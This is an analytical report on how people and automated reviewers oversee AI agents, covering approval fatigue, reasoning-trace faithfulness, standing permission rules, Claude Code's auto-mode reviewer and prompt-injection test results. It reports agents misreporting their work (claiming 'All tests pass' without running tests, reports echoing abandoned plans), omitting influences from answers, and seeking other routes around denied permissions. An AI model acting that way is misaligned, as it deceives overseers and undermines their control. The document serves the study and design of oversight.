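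Senior review is reasonable if senior engineers know things that the author doesn't. In the incident that Amazon describes, a senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date. But one who relied on the same wiki would probably have approved the change, as the third reviewer at Citibank approved the payment. Senior engineers also have less time to review each change if AI tools increase the number of changes.

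Sign-off also affects who takes the blame. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes* lists diffused responsibility among the objections to double-checking, since each nurse can rely on the other. A final approver can instead be blamed for too much. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who are blamed when a system they could not really control fails. A senior engineer who must approve dozens of unfamiliar changes a day could be in that position.

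*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." Brandwine prefers automated limits, narrow permissions and logs that trace each agent's actions to a responsible person. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI agent services and benefits commercially if customers drop manual approval. Brandwine's remarks are about rapid, repeated approvals, so they may not apply to a senior engineer reviewing an occasional change to a critical system.

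## Whether reviewers use the reasoning they are shown

Many agents display a reasoning trace, the text in which an AI system sets out its steps or its grounds for an action. The trace helps an approval step only if reviewers open it and make better decisions as a result. Surveys and observation give some idea of how often reviewers open it, but an experiment is needed to find out whether it changes their decisions and whether those changes are improvements.

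### How often reviewers open the reasoning

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0% of 115 practitioners said they check the reasoning trace, logs or trajectory (the sequence of steps an agent took). That answer combines text the model writes with records other software keeps, so the share who read the reasoning could be well below 67.0%. Slightly more, 73.9%, said they review the agent's changes by hand.

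Of those who answered the later questions, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning closely made him "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. Another said the reasoning disappeared once the final answer arrived, and a third found the history of operations hard to validate.

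There is little direct evidence to test these answers against. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged an agent's finished work with a summary and the full trace on the same screen. Participants used the full trace 14 times in 105 reviews, or in at most 13% of them, and half of the participants never used it. The summary reduced their need for the trace, but they also knew that their job was to find errors, which most users of an approval prompt don't have in mind.

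Eye-tracking studies have so far covered chatbot answers rather than reasoning traces. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that people pay more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. If reviewers read traces the same way, they are more likely to miss a doubt near the end than one near the start.

People who try to find errors in a long trace also read it selectively. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants examined the initial plan, others looked for key assumptions, and others treated repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Participants complained about the length, and self-corrections made it hard to connect a conclusion with its premises. Some gave up judging the trace by itself and searched the web to check its claims.

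### Errors that people missed in an agent's trace

The 105 reviews come from the second of three studies in which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested Magentic-UI, an agent that controls a web browser. Its trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the prices of aquarium tickets and annual passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

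Reading the trace did not always help. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained only two of them. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust the result anyway.

The second study replaced the long trace with shorter summaries. Participants saw an agent's answer to a finished task and judged whether it was correct.

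| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers recognised | Average time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short justification with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | Which requirements the answer met, and what the agent had assumed | 15 of 23 (65%) | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary was tested on its own set of tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the ranking may reflect which errors were easier to spot. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow sensible steps and still copy the wrong price at one of them, and a flowchart of the steps doesn't show that mistake.

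For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the outputs were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

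| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct output | 5.0 | 4.7 |

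Participants did not catch a larger share of wrong outputs with the new interface. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because participants stopped rejecting two correct outputs. They made correct rejections about 40 seconds sooner, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

The new interface raised participants' confidence most when they accepted a wrong output. With the ordinary trace, they were noticeably less sure of their mistaken acceptances than of their correct ones, so doubt was a useful reason to recheck the output. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both.

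The researchers suggest that the green check marks were responsible, but they did not test this. The explanation is plausible because the marks relied on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the screen showed a check mark with links to what looked like evidence. Participants who found the error had a reason to doubt the check marks, while those who missed it saw only more support for the wrong answer. People also tended to check the easy things, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text. Confirming one part can make someone more confident in the whole answer even when the mistake is elsewhere.

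The increase in confidence is uncertain because it comes from comparing 11 mistaken acceptances with 11 others, and its 95% interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the two interfaces. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### Experiments that show or hide a model's reasoning

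These studies compared ways of presenting a trace, but every participant was given one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included a group that saw no reasoning. Its participants were high school graduates who judged a model's answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

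| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted more right answers than people who saw no reasoning, but accepted wrong answers at the same rate. For the full trace, then, the results do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since people who saw it accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers.

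Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference between two rows has a margin of error of roughly 13 or 14 percentage points. Showing the full trace improved judgements of right answers by barely more than that. Reviewers caught wrong answers most often when shown both sides, but the 7-point advantage over showing nothing could easily be chance.

The result for summaries may matter most for an approval step, because Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary rather than the original trace. The summary changed acceptance little in either direction.

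The traces seem to have influenced decisions. When participants rated a trace as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they rated it as unhelpful. But they judged correctly less often when they rated the trace as helpful (56%) than when they rated it as unhelpful (67%). Participants who already believed an answer may have rated its reasoning more favorably, so these figures don't prove that a convincing trace misleads people.

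In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's conclusion similarly found fewer of the flaws in its reasoning. Haste is unlikely to explain this, since removing the fastest responses left detection rates about the same. Omissions were the most troublesome kind of flaw. In 27.5% of the trials with an omission, the participant missed it and also reported strong agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% of the trials with a contradiction. An agent's reasons for deleting the old branches could likewise look complete if they left out the possibility that a colleague still used one.

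Contradictions in an explanation may even help a reader. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when they were given links to sources.

### When checking is worth the effort

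*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found the same problem with explanations before reasoning models existed. About 100 online workers in each group used an AI's recommendations to classify product reviews or answer law school admission questions. For the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% with an explanation added. Explanations written by an expert did no better on the law school questions.

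Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that such explanations fail because checking them is too much work. Reading an argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage. Judging the ingredients in a photograph of a meal, as in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, takes about as much effort with an AI's list of ingredients as without one. In either case, people can save effort only by accepting the answer without checking it.

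To test this, they ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and when the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall. The results mostly followed the effort that a check required:

- In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, where finding the way alone was slow, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits.
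- Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze step by step.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.
- Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced mistaken acceptances.

The written directions are the closest match to a reasoning trace, since both are long, sequential and separate from the thing they describe. But a maze is unusually easy to explain well, because everyone can see the walls and the path showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong. A command that deletes the wrong database may have no equivalent of the blue line unless the software knows which database is right.

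The earlier calculation for asking reviewers a written question applies to any check. A check is worthwhile when the expected loss it avoids is greater than the effort it takes. That expected loss is the probability that the request is dangerous, times the increase in the catch rate, times the harm a missed request would cause.

Suppose an agent asks to delete a database, and there is a 1% chance that it has chosen the wrong one. Rebuilding a wrongly deleted database would take 10,000 minutes of work, so the expected loss is 100 minutes. The reviewer can read a 2,000-word trace or follow a link to the line in a settings file that names the database in use. Both catch rates below are assumptions.

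| Check | Time | Rise in catch rate | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the trace | 8.3 minutes | 5 percentage points | 5 minutes |
| Open the settings file | 0.5 minutes | 50 points | 50 minutes |

Reading the trace would have to raise the catch rate by more than 8.3 points to be worthwhile, and here it doesn't. A small increase is realistic if the agent has confused two databases, because its reasoning will probably contain the same confusion. Opening the settings file is worthwhile even for a reviewer who bears only a tenth of the loss, because it takes half a minute and saves them 5 minutes.

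If something about the request raises the reviewer's estimate of the chance of a mistake from 1% to 20%, reading the trace becomes worthwhile because it would avoid an expected loss of 100 minutes. Some participants in the first Magentic-UI study worked this way, looking into a result only when it seemed unlikely. This saves effort but misses mistakes that look normal, such as a plausible but wrong estimate of a ticket price.

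The rule also assumes that people know how much a check will reveal. Someone who has read many traces without finding a problem can't easily tell whether there were no problems or the traces didn't show them.

### Whether the reasoning matches what the agent did

A trace is useful to a careful reader only if it is accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared three records from 5,851 real coding sessions, most of them in Claude Code: the plan the agent wrote before acting, its final report to the user, and the log of actions that the surrounding software kept.

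A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. A useful summary leaves out most details, so this figure alone doesn't show that the reports were bad. Leaving out irreversible actions would matter more. The researchers found 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as recursive deletions, but give no separate figure for how often reports mentioned them.

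The reports were also about equally incomplete whether or not a developer later had to change the agent's code. The difference was 1.6 percentage points, too small for a user to treat an incomplete report as a sign that the code needs changing.

Plans are more relevant to approval, because a user can still refuse one. Agents never carried out about 28% of the steps in their stated plans. That is probably an overestimate, because the language model that extracted the steps sometimes listed ones the agent had not stated (33 of 171 in a hand-checked sample). Many of those would count as not carried out. Departing from a plan is often sensible once an agent has seen the code, and it did not make later human corrections more likely. But a user who approves a plan has not necessarily approved what the agent goes on to do.

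The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. So a user who approved the plan could read a report that seems to confirm it, even though the agent did something else. The comparison used only the order of broad types of action, such as reading or writing files, so it is weak evidence of whether any particular sentence was false.

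Some sentences clearly lacked support. One agent reported "All tests pass" although the log showed that it had only searched the text of the test files, without running any tests. If the agent then asked to publish the code, a reviewer who relied on that sentence would approve untested software.

It is fairly simple to check a claim about an action against a log, but a log can't show why the model chose the action, so researchers test stated reasons by changing what the model sees. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave models questions with hints that could influence their answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers. Two other models acknowledged it in 97.8% of traces but in only 3.0% and 5.3% of answers. These three had extreme gaps, and the percentages depend on how a classifier defines an acknowledgement. Still, they show that a trace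 can contain a relevant fact that the answer leaves out. If a product hides the trace, or summarises it without that fact, the reviewer can't see the fact.

Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues responds to deletion requests by asking the agent why it wants to delete the file. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the reasoning of three models, which reliably changed the models' answers, and then asked them to explain the change. For the most extreme insertions, more than 90% of the explanations did not mention the inserted text and gave unrelated reasons instead. Inserted text is an artificial case, and models may account better for reasoning they produced themselves.

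Traces can be misleading without any such interference. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions and looked for signs of this, such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that contradict each other and justifying it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others, but some of their reasoning still did not reflect how they had reached the answer. Palod and colleagues cite similar results, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025).

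Software can spare the reviewer some of this checking by comparing the agent's account with recorded events, as the linked summaries of the invoice task did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed result, such as passing tests, if the log contains no action that would have verified it. A reviewer could read such a mark in a second, but producing it reliably is harder. The researchers had a language model judge whether logs supported agents' claims, then checked by hand 99 of its verdicts on claims that simple text matching could not settle. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human check found unsupported.

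## Which actions are put to a person at all

A reviewer can refuse only the requests they are shown, and there are several ways to show them fewer. A user can set a standing rule to allow, ask about or refuse a whole class of actions. A second model can review requests automatically, or the software can ask only at chosen points in a task. Each method saves time, but the evidence is mixed on whether people then judge the remaining requests better.

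### Users who turn the prompts off

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, according to Anthropic. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing every command and 43% had one allowing an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run any command. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. Nearly half of all users have a rule this broad if the percentages cover all users, and about a quarter do if they cover only those who wrote a rule.

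Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode, in which the agent runs almost everything without a prompt. That group includes both people who once turned off the prompt for a test command and people who turned off almost all prompts. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is a better guide to how much work went unreviewed.

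If a share *s* of dangerous commands never produces a prompt, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the rest, the approval step stops (1 − *s*)*c* of all dangerous commands. With *s* at 25% and *c* at 13.6%, the rate from Anthropic's trial with planted commands, that is 10.2%. The true *s* could be higher, because broad rules remove prompts from other sessions too, or lower, if people use bypass mode mainly in isolated environments where little can go wrong.

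### Standing rules in a trial with 113 people

In August 2026, Yan tested whether rules written in advance protect people better than prompts. The participants, US residents who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a lounge pass, reading bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

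One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had already reviewed the actions. It allowed eight and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

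| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overstepping actions blocked | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 of 238 (59.7%) | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, with doubtful actions sent to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 166 of 308 (53.9%) | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 97 of 245 (39.6%) | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

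After Yan adjusted for the action and its position in the day, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than requiring approval of every action (95% range 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the necessary actions under all three designs.

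Showing people fewer prompts did not improve their decisions in this trial. Automated review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and raised the share of them that deserved refusal from 39% to 70%. People who saw the reduced set refused a slightly smaller share of the overstepping actions than people who saw all 18, though the difference could be due to chance. But 18 prompts in about ten minutes leave little time for approval fatigue to set in, so the trial can't show what fewer prompts would do over a working week.

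### Why the rules protected people so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "never" rules blocked 31 overstepping actions without prompting the user, and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them (66.8%). People who had to approve every action allowed only 40.3% of the same seven actions.

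Part of that gap is a selection effect. Someone who strongly objects to an assistant reading their messages can choose "never" and then sees no prompt about it, so the prompts go to more permissive people. But selection can't explain why the standing rules blocked less in total, because the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. If participants had refused prompted actions as often as the people who were asked about every action, this design would have blocked about 61% of the overstepping actions, roughly the same as asking about every action.

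The trial does not show why they approved so many. They may have felt that writing rules had already dealt with the risk, or they may have chosen "ask" for actions they expected to approve. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so that feeling did not indicate how much they blocked.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible. Before the task, participants had judged two examples in each category, and in 66 of the 140 cases they gave the two examples different answers. A single rule could not fit both answers, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. But when people had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, they made that answer their rule in only 11 of 22 cases. The clearest missed opportunity was private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked two overstepping actions and no necessary ones. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, though they couldn't have known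 which actions would come up.

Not every approval in this trial was a mistake. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm the flight as overstepping because nobody had requested it, but 88% of the people who saw every action allowed it, perhaps because they welcomed the call. That explanation is less plausible for the 17 of 23 people with an "ask" rule who let the assistant read their private messages, although no real messages were involved.

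Assignment to the groups was only partly random, because Yan added participants to the standing-rule group alone after the initial recruitment. These later participants did not create the result, since among the 94 from the initial recruitment the rules did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less than approval of every action (95% range 9.8 to 40.2). But only 16 of those 94 were in the standing-rule group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others. Such an uneven split would be unusual if each group was equally likely. More people may have quit when they had to write rules, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

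Rules also depend on software correctly identifying the actions they cover. In a separate test of the software that sorts tools into categories, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised the share of harmless tools that the rule interrupted from 4% to 7%.

Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on repeated decisions, such as always allowing messages to one recipient but asking about new recipients. For a reversible action, the assistant could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The trial did not test either idea.

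### How auto mode handles allowed and blocked actions

Claude Code's auto mode combines standing rules with an automated reviewer. Anthropic's documentation describes the order in which the program decides:

1. The program applies the user's own rules. Narrow "allow" rules, "ask" rules and "deny" rules still work, but the program sets aside rules broad enough to allow almost any command.
2. It allows actions that only read information and edits inside the project folder, with a few exceptions.
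3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands, to the automated reviewer.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer approach. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the results of earlier commands because they might contain planted instructions.

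The March 2026 version reviewed actions in two stages. A quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees and missed 6.6% of the 52 real overstepping actions mentioned earlier. A slower stage then re-examined the flagged actions, which reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

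At these rates, if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer would block about five of every 1,000 actions, usually including the dangerous one. If a person saw only the blocked actions, about 17% of them would be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all actions, and the person would have far more reason to look closely.

If blocked actions went to a person, that person could also approve the dangerous ones. Under automated review in Yan's trial, people approved 46% of the dangerous actions that reached them. At that rate, blocking actions and then asking a person would stop about 45% of all dangerous actions, compared with 83% if the blocks stood. Auto mode therefore returns most blocked actions to the agent first, and the user has to step in to overrule a block. According to the documentation, writing "you can force-push" is not enough to permit the agent to overwrite a branch's history.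 The user has to name the branch, which ties approval to a specific detail, as did the dialogs that made people type a publisher's name.

Auto mode also treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. It rereads the conversation at every check, so the instruction no longer has an effect if compaction removes it. Compaction may have removed Summer Yue's instruction about her emails. Anthropic's documentation recommends a "deny" rule when a user needs a guarantee that an action will be blocked.

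### Comparisons between modes and products

In its analysis of flagged sessions, Anthropic found more unrequested harm under manual approval than in auto mode at every level of severity it tested. But users had chosen their own mode, so the mode itself may not explain the difference. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic could make a better comparison by measuring how the number of harmful actions per 1,000 sessions changed on each set of plans after that date. This would measure the effect of changing the default, which is what a company controls.

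OpenAI's Codex has similar controls. According to Yan's summary of OpenAI's documentation, it offers approval modes, fixed policies and a sandbox enforced by the operating system. It also has an Auto-review mode, which Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare with auto mode in July 2026. The testers made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, planting malicious instructions in material that the agents read.

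| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without an automated reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with one |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |

Codex's automated reviewer appears to have prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer, so the test gives almost no evidence of how much auto mode's reviewer adds, and the right-hand column doesn't show that it is better than Codex's. The test also left out safeguards built into each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. Neither column measures dangers other than planted instructions, such as an agent deleting the wrong thing because it misunderstood its user.

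### Confirmation at chosen points in a task

Another way to limit prompts is to let an agent complete several steps and then ask whether the result so far is right. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where to place such checks. They first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. After noticing a wrong result, participants usually went back to the beginning, inspected each step until they found the error, explained the correction and waited while the agent redid the rest.

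A late check makes this search and the repeated work longer, while frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong. Suppose that step *i* is known to be correct and the next check comes after step *j*. With the same costs for every step, the expected time to finish is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* · *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*ₘ [(*m* − *i*)*D* + *K* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*R* + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum covers each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *C* is the time for one check, *P* the probability that all the steps since *i* are correct, and *Q*ₘ the probability that the first error is at step *m*. Inspecting one step takes *D*, explaining the correction *K* and redoing one step *R*. *V* is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step. The software starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each step.

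In an example with five steps, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two right and an 85% to 90% chance for each of the others. If checking, inspecting and redoing all take the same time, the best places to check once step 1 is confirmed are after steps 2, 3 and 5.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person used both the calculated checks and a single check at the end. The calculated checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. People also spent 38% less time on each check, since they had fewer steps to consider.

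Extra checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The agents also made mistakes far more often than a dangerous request rate of 1 in 1,000 would imply. At the accuracy used for shopping, an eight-step task has a 34% chance of being error-free.

The experiment measured time, not harm prevented. The formula assumes that a check always reveals an error, but in the initial observations people failed to find the error in 5 of 40 tasks. It also assumes that the agent can redo any step, which is not possible once the agent has deleted the only copy of a file. A check has to come before that deletion, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues propose mandatory checks for high-stakes actions but did not test them.

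Leaving the timing of checks to users would be risky. Participants thought shopping was trivial and would need few checks, but the agent made more mistakes per step in shopping than in the other two tasks.

### A rule for when to ask

Approving a plan or a stage of a task covers many actions together, so an agent still needs a way to decide which single actions to bring to a person. Asking is worthwhile by the same test as the checks described earlier:

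*p* × *L* × *c* > *t*,

where *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the catch rate and *t* the cost of reviewing one request. The rule again leaves out false rejections.

The catch rate may itself fall as requests pile up. The table uses the 17% that Anthropic's testers caught early in a session and the 5% they caught after 50 or more prompts. If a review costs half a minute, including the interruption, the action has to be at least this risky to justify asking:

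| Loss if the action is harmful | Minimum probability of harm at a 17% catch rate | Minimum probability of harm at a 5% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, such as redoing an edit | 29% | 100% |
| 1,000 minutes | 1 in 340 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 minutes, such as rebuilding a database | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1,000 |

Asking a person to approve an easily repaired edit is rarely worth the interruption, but asking before a database is deleted can be worthwhile even if the reviewer is tired. Each unnecessary prompt may also make the reviewer less useful for the next one.

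In a hypothetical session of 100 actions, each harmful action would cause a loss of 10,000 minutes. Ten of the actions are risky, each with a 1 in 100 chance of harm, and ninety are routine, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. If reviewers are asked about all 100 and catch 5% of the harmful ones, the reviews take 50 minutes and prevent an expected loss of about 55 minutes. If they are asked about only the risky ones and catch 17% of those that are harmful, the reviews take 5 minutes and prevent an expected loss of 170 minutes.

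This calculation assumes that repetition causes the whole decline from 17% to 5%, which the trial did not establish. It also assumes that software can tell which actions are risky. If the software sends the reviewer fewer than about 29% of the harmful actions (5% divided by 17%), asking the reviewer about every action would stop more of them. The software could easily misclassify a command such as `python3 setup.py`, which looks the same whether it is safe or destructive.

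The rule can also show when a person should check what an automated reviewer has already allowed. Suppose that the automated reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and that people catch 5.2% of those, as the testers did. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, and harm would mean a loss of 10,000 minutes, a person's review prevents an expected loss of about 5 seconds, far less than the half minute it takes. For a production change with a 1 in 100 chance of the same loss, the review prevents about 53 seconds, so it is worthwhile even though the person would miss most of the dangerous actions the automated reviewer allowed. The two rates come from different sets of actions, but the calculation is consistent with Anthropic's advice that users personally review high-stakes production changes.

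### Fewer approvals, and which ones to keep

Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security bases his criticism of repeated approvals on what he calls normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compares this with a nurse who answers every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, misses a real emergency.

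Brandwine prefers automated limits in layers. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on its current task. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*, Amazon's position is to keep human approval only where it is absolutely necessary and to set much stricter limits for agents that can delete databases or move money.

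Prohibiting an action works however tired people are, but the same action may be necessary tomorrow, so employees push for broad access. Brandwine also says that an agent trying to delete and recreate a database may look for another route when it lacks permission. In his experience, explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service has worked better, though an explanation, unlike a missing permission, works only if the model follows it. Although a log that names the responsible person can't restore the database, it may encourage more careful set-up.

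Some customers who use Anthropic's auto mode keep human approval for selected work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which Anthropic published to promote the feature, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and then checks each of the agent's actions by hand. An engineer at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, does not let auto mode approve emails or chat messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, prohibit the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete whole folders.

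To leave auto mode by hand, the user has to notice that the risk has changed. The Gusto engineer switches to "accept edits" mode, which, according to Anthropic's documentation, still lets the agent delete many files inside the project folder without asking. An "ask" rule for a specific command is more dependable because it prompts the user even in auto mode, and even if the user has forgotten the rule.

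The strongest reason to keep some approvals is that users know what they have agreed to. Auto mode's reviewer misjudged this in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. In the case of the old branches, software can detect that the command would delete them from a shared server, but only the user knows whether they meant those branches or the copies on their own machine. A prompt asking which they meant would take a few seconds to answer.
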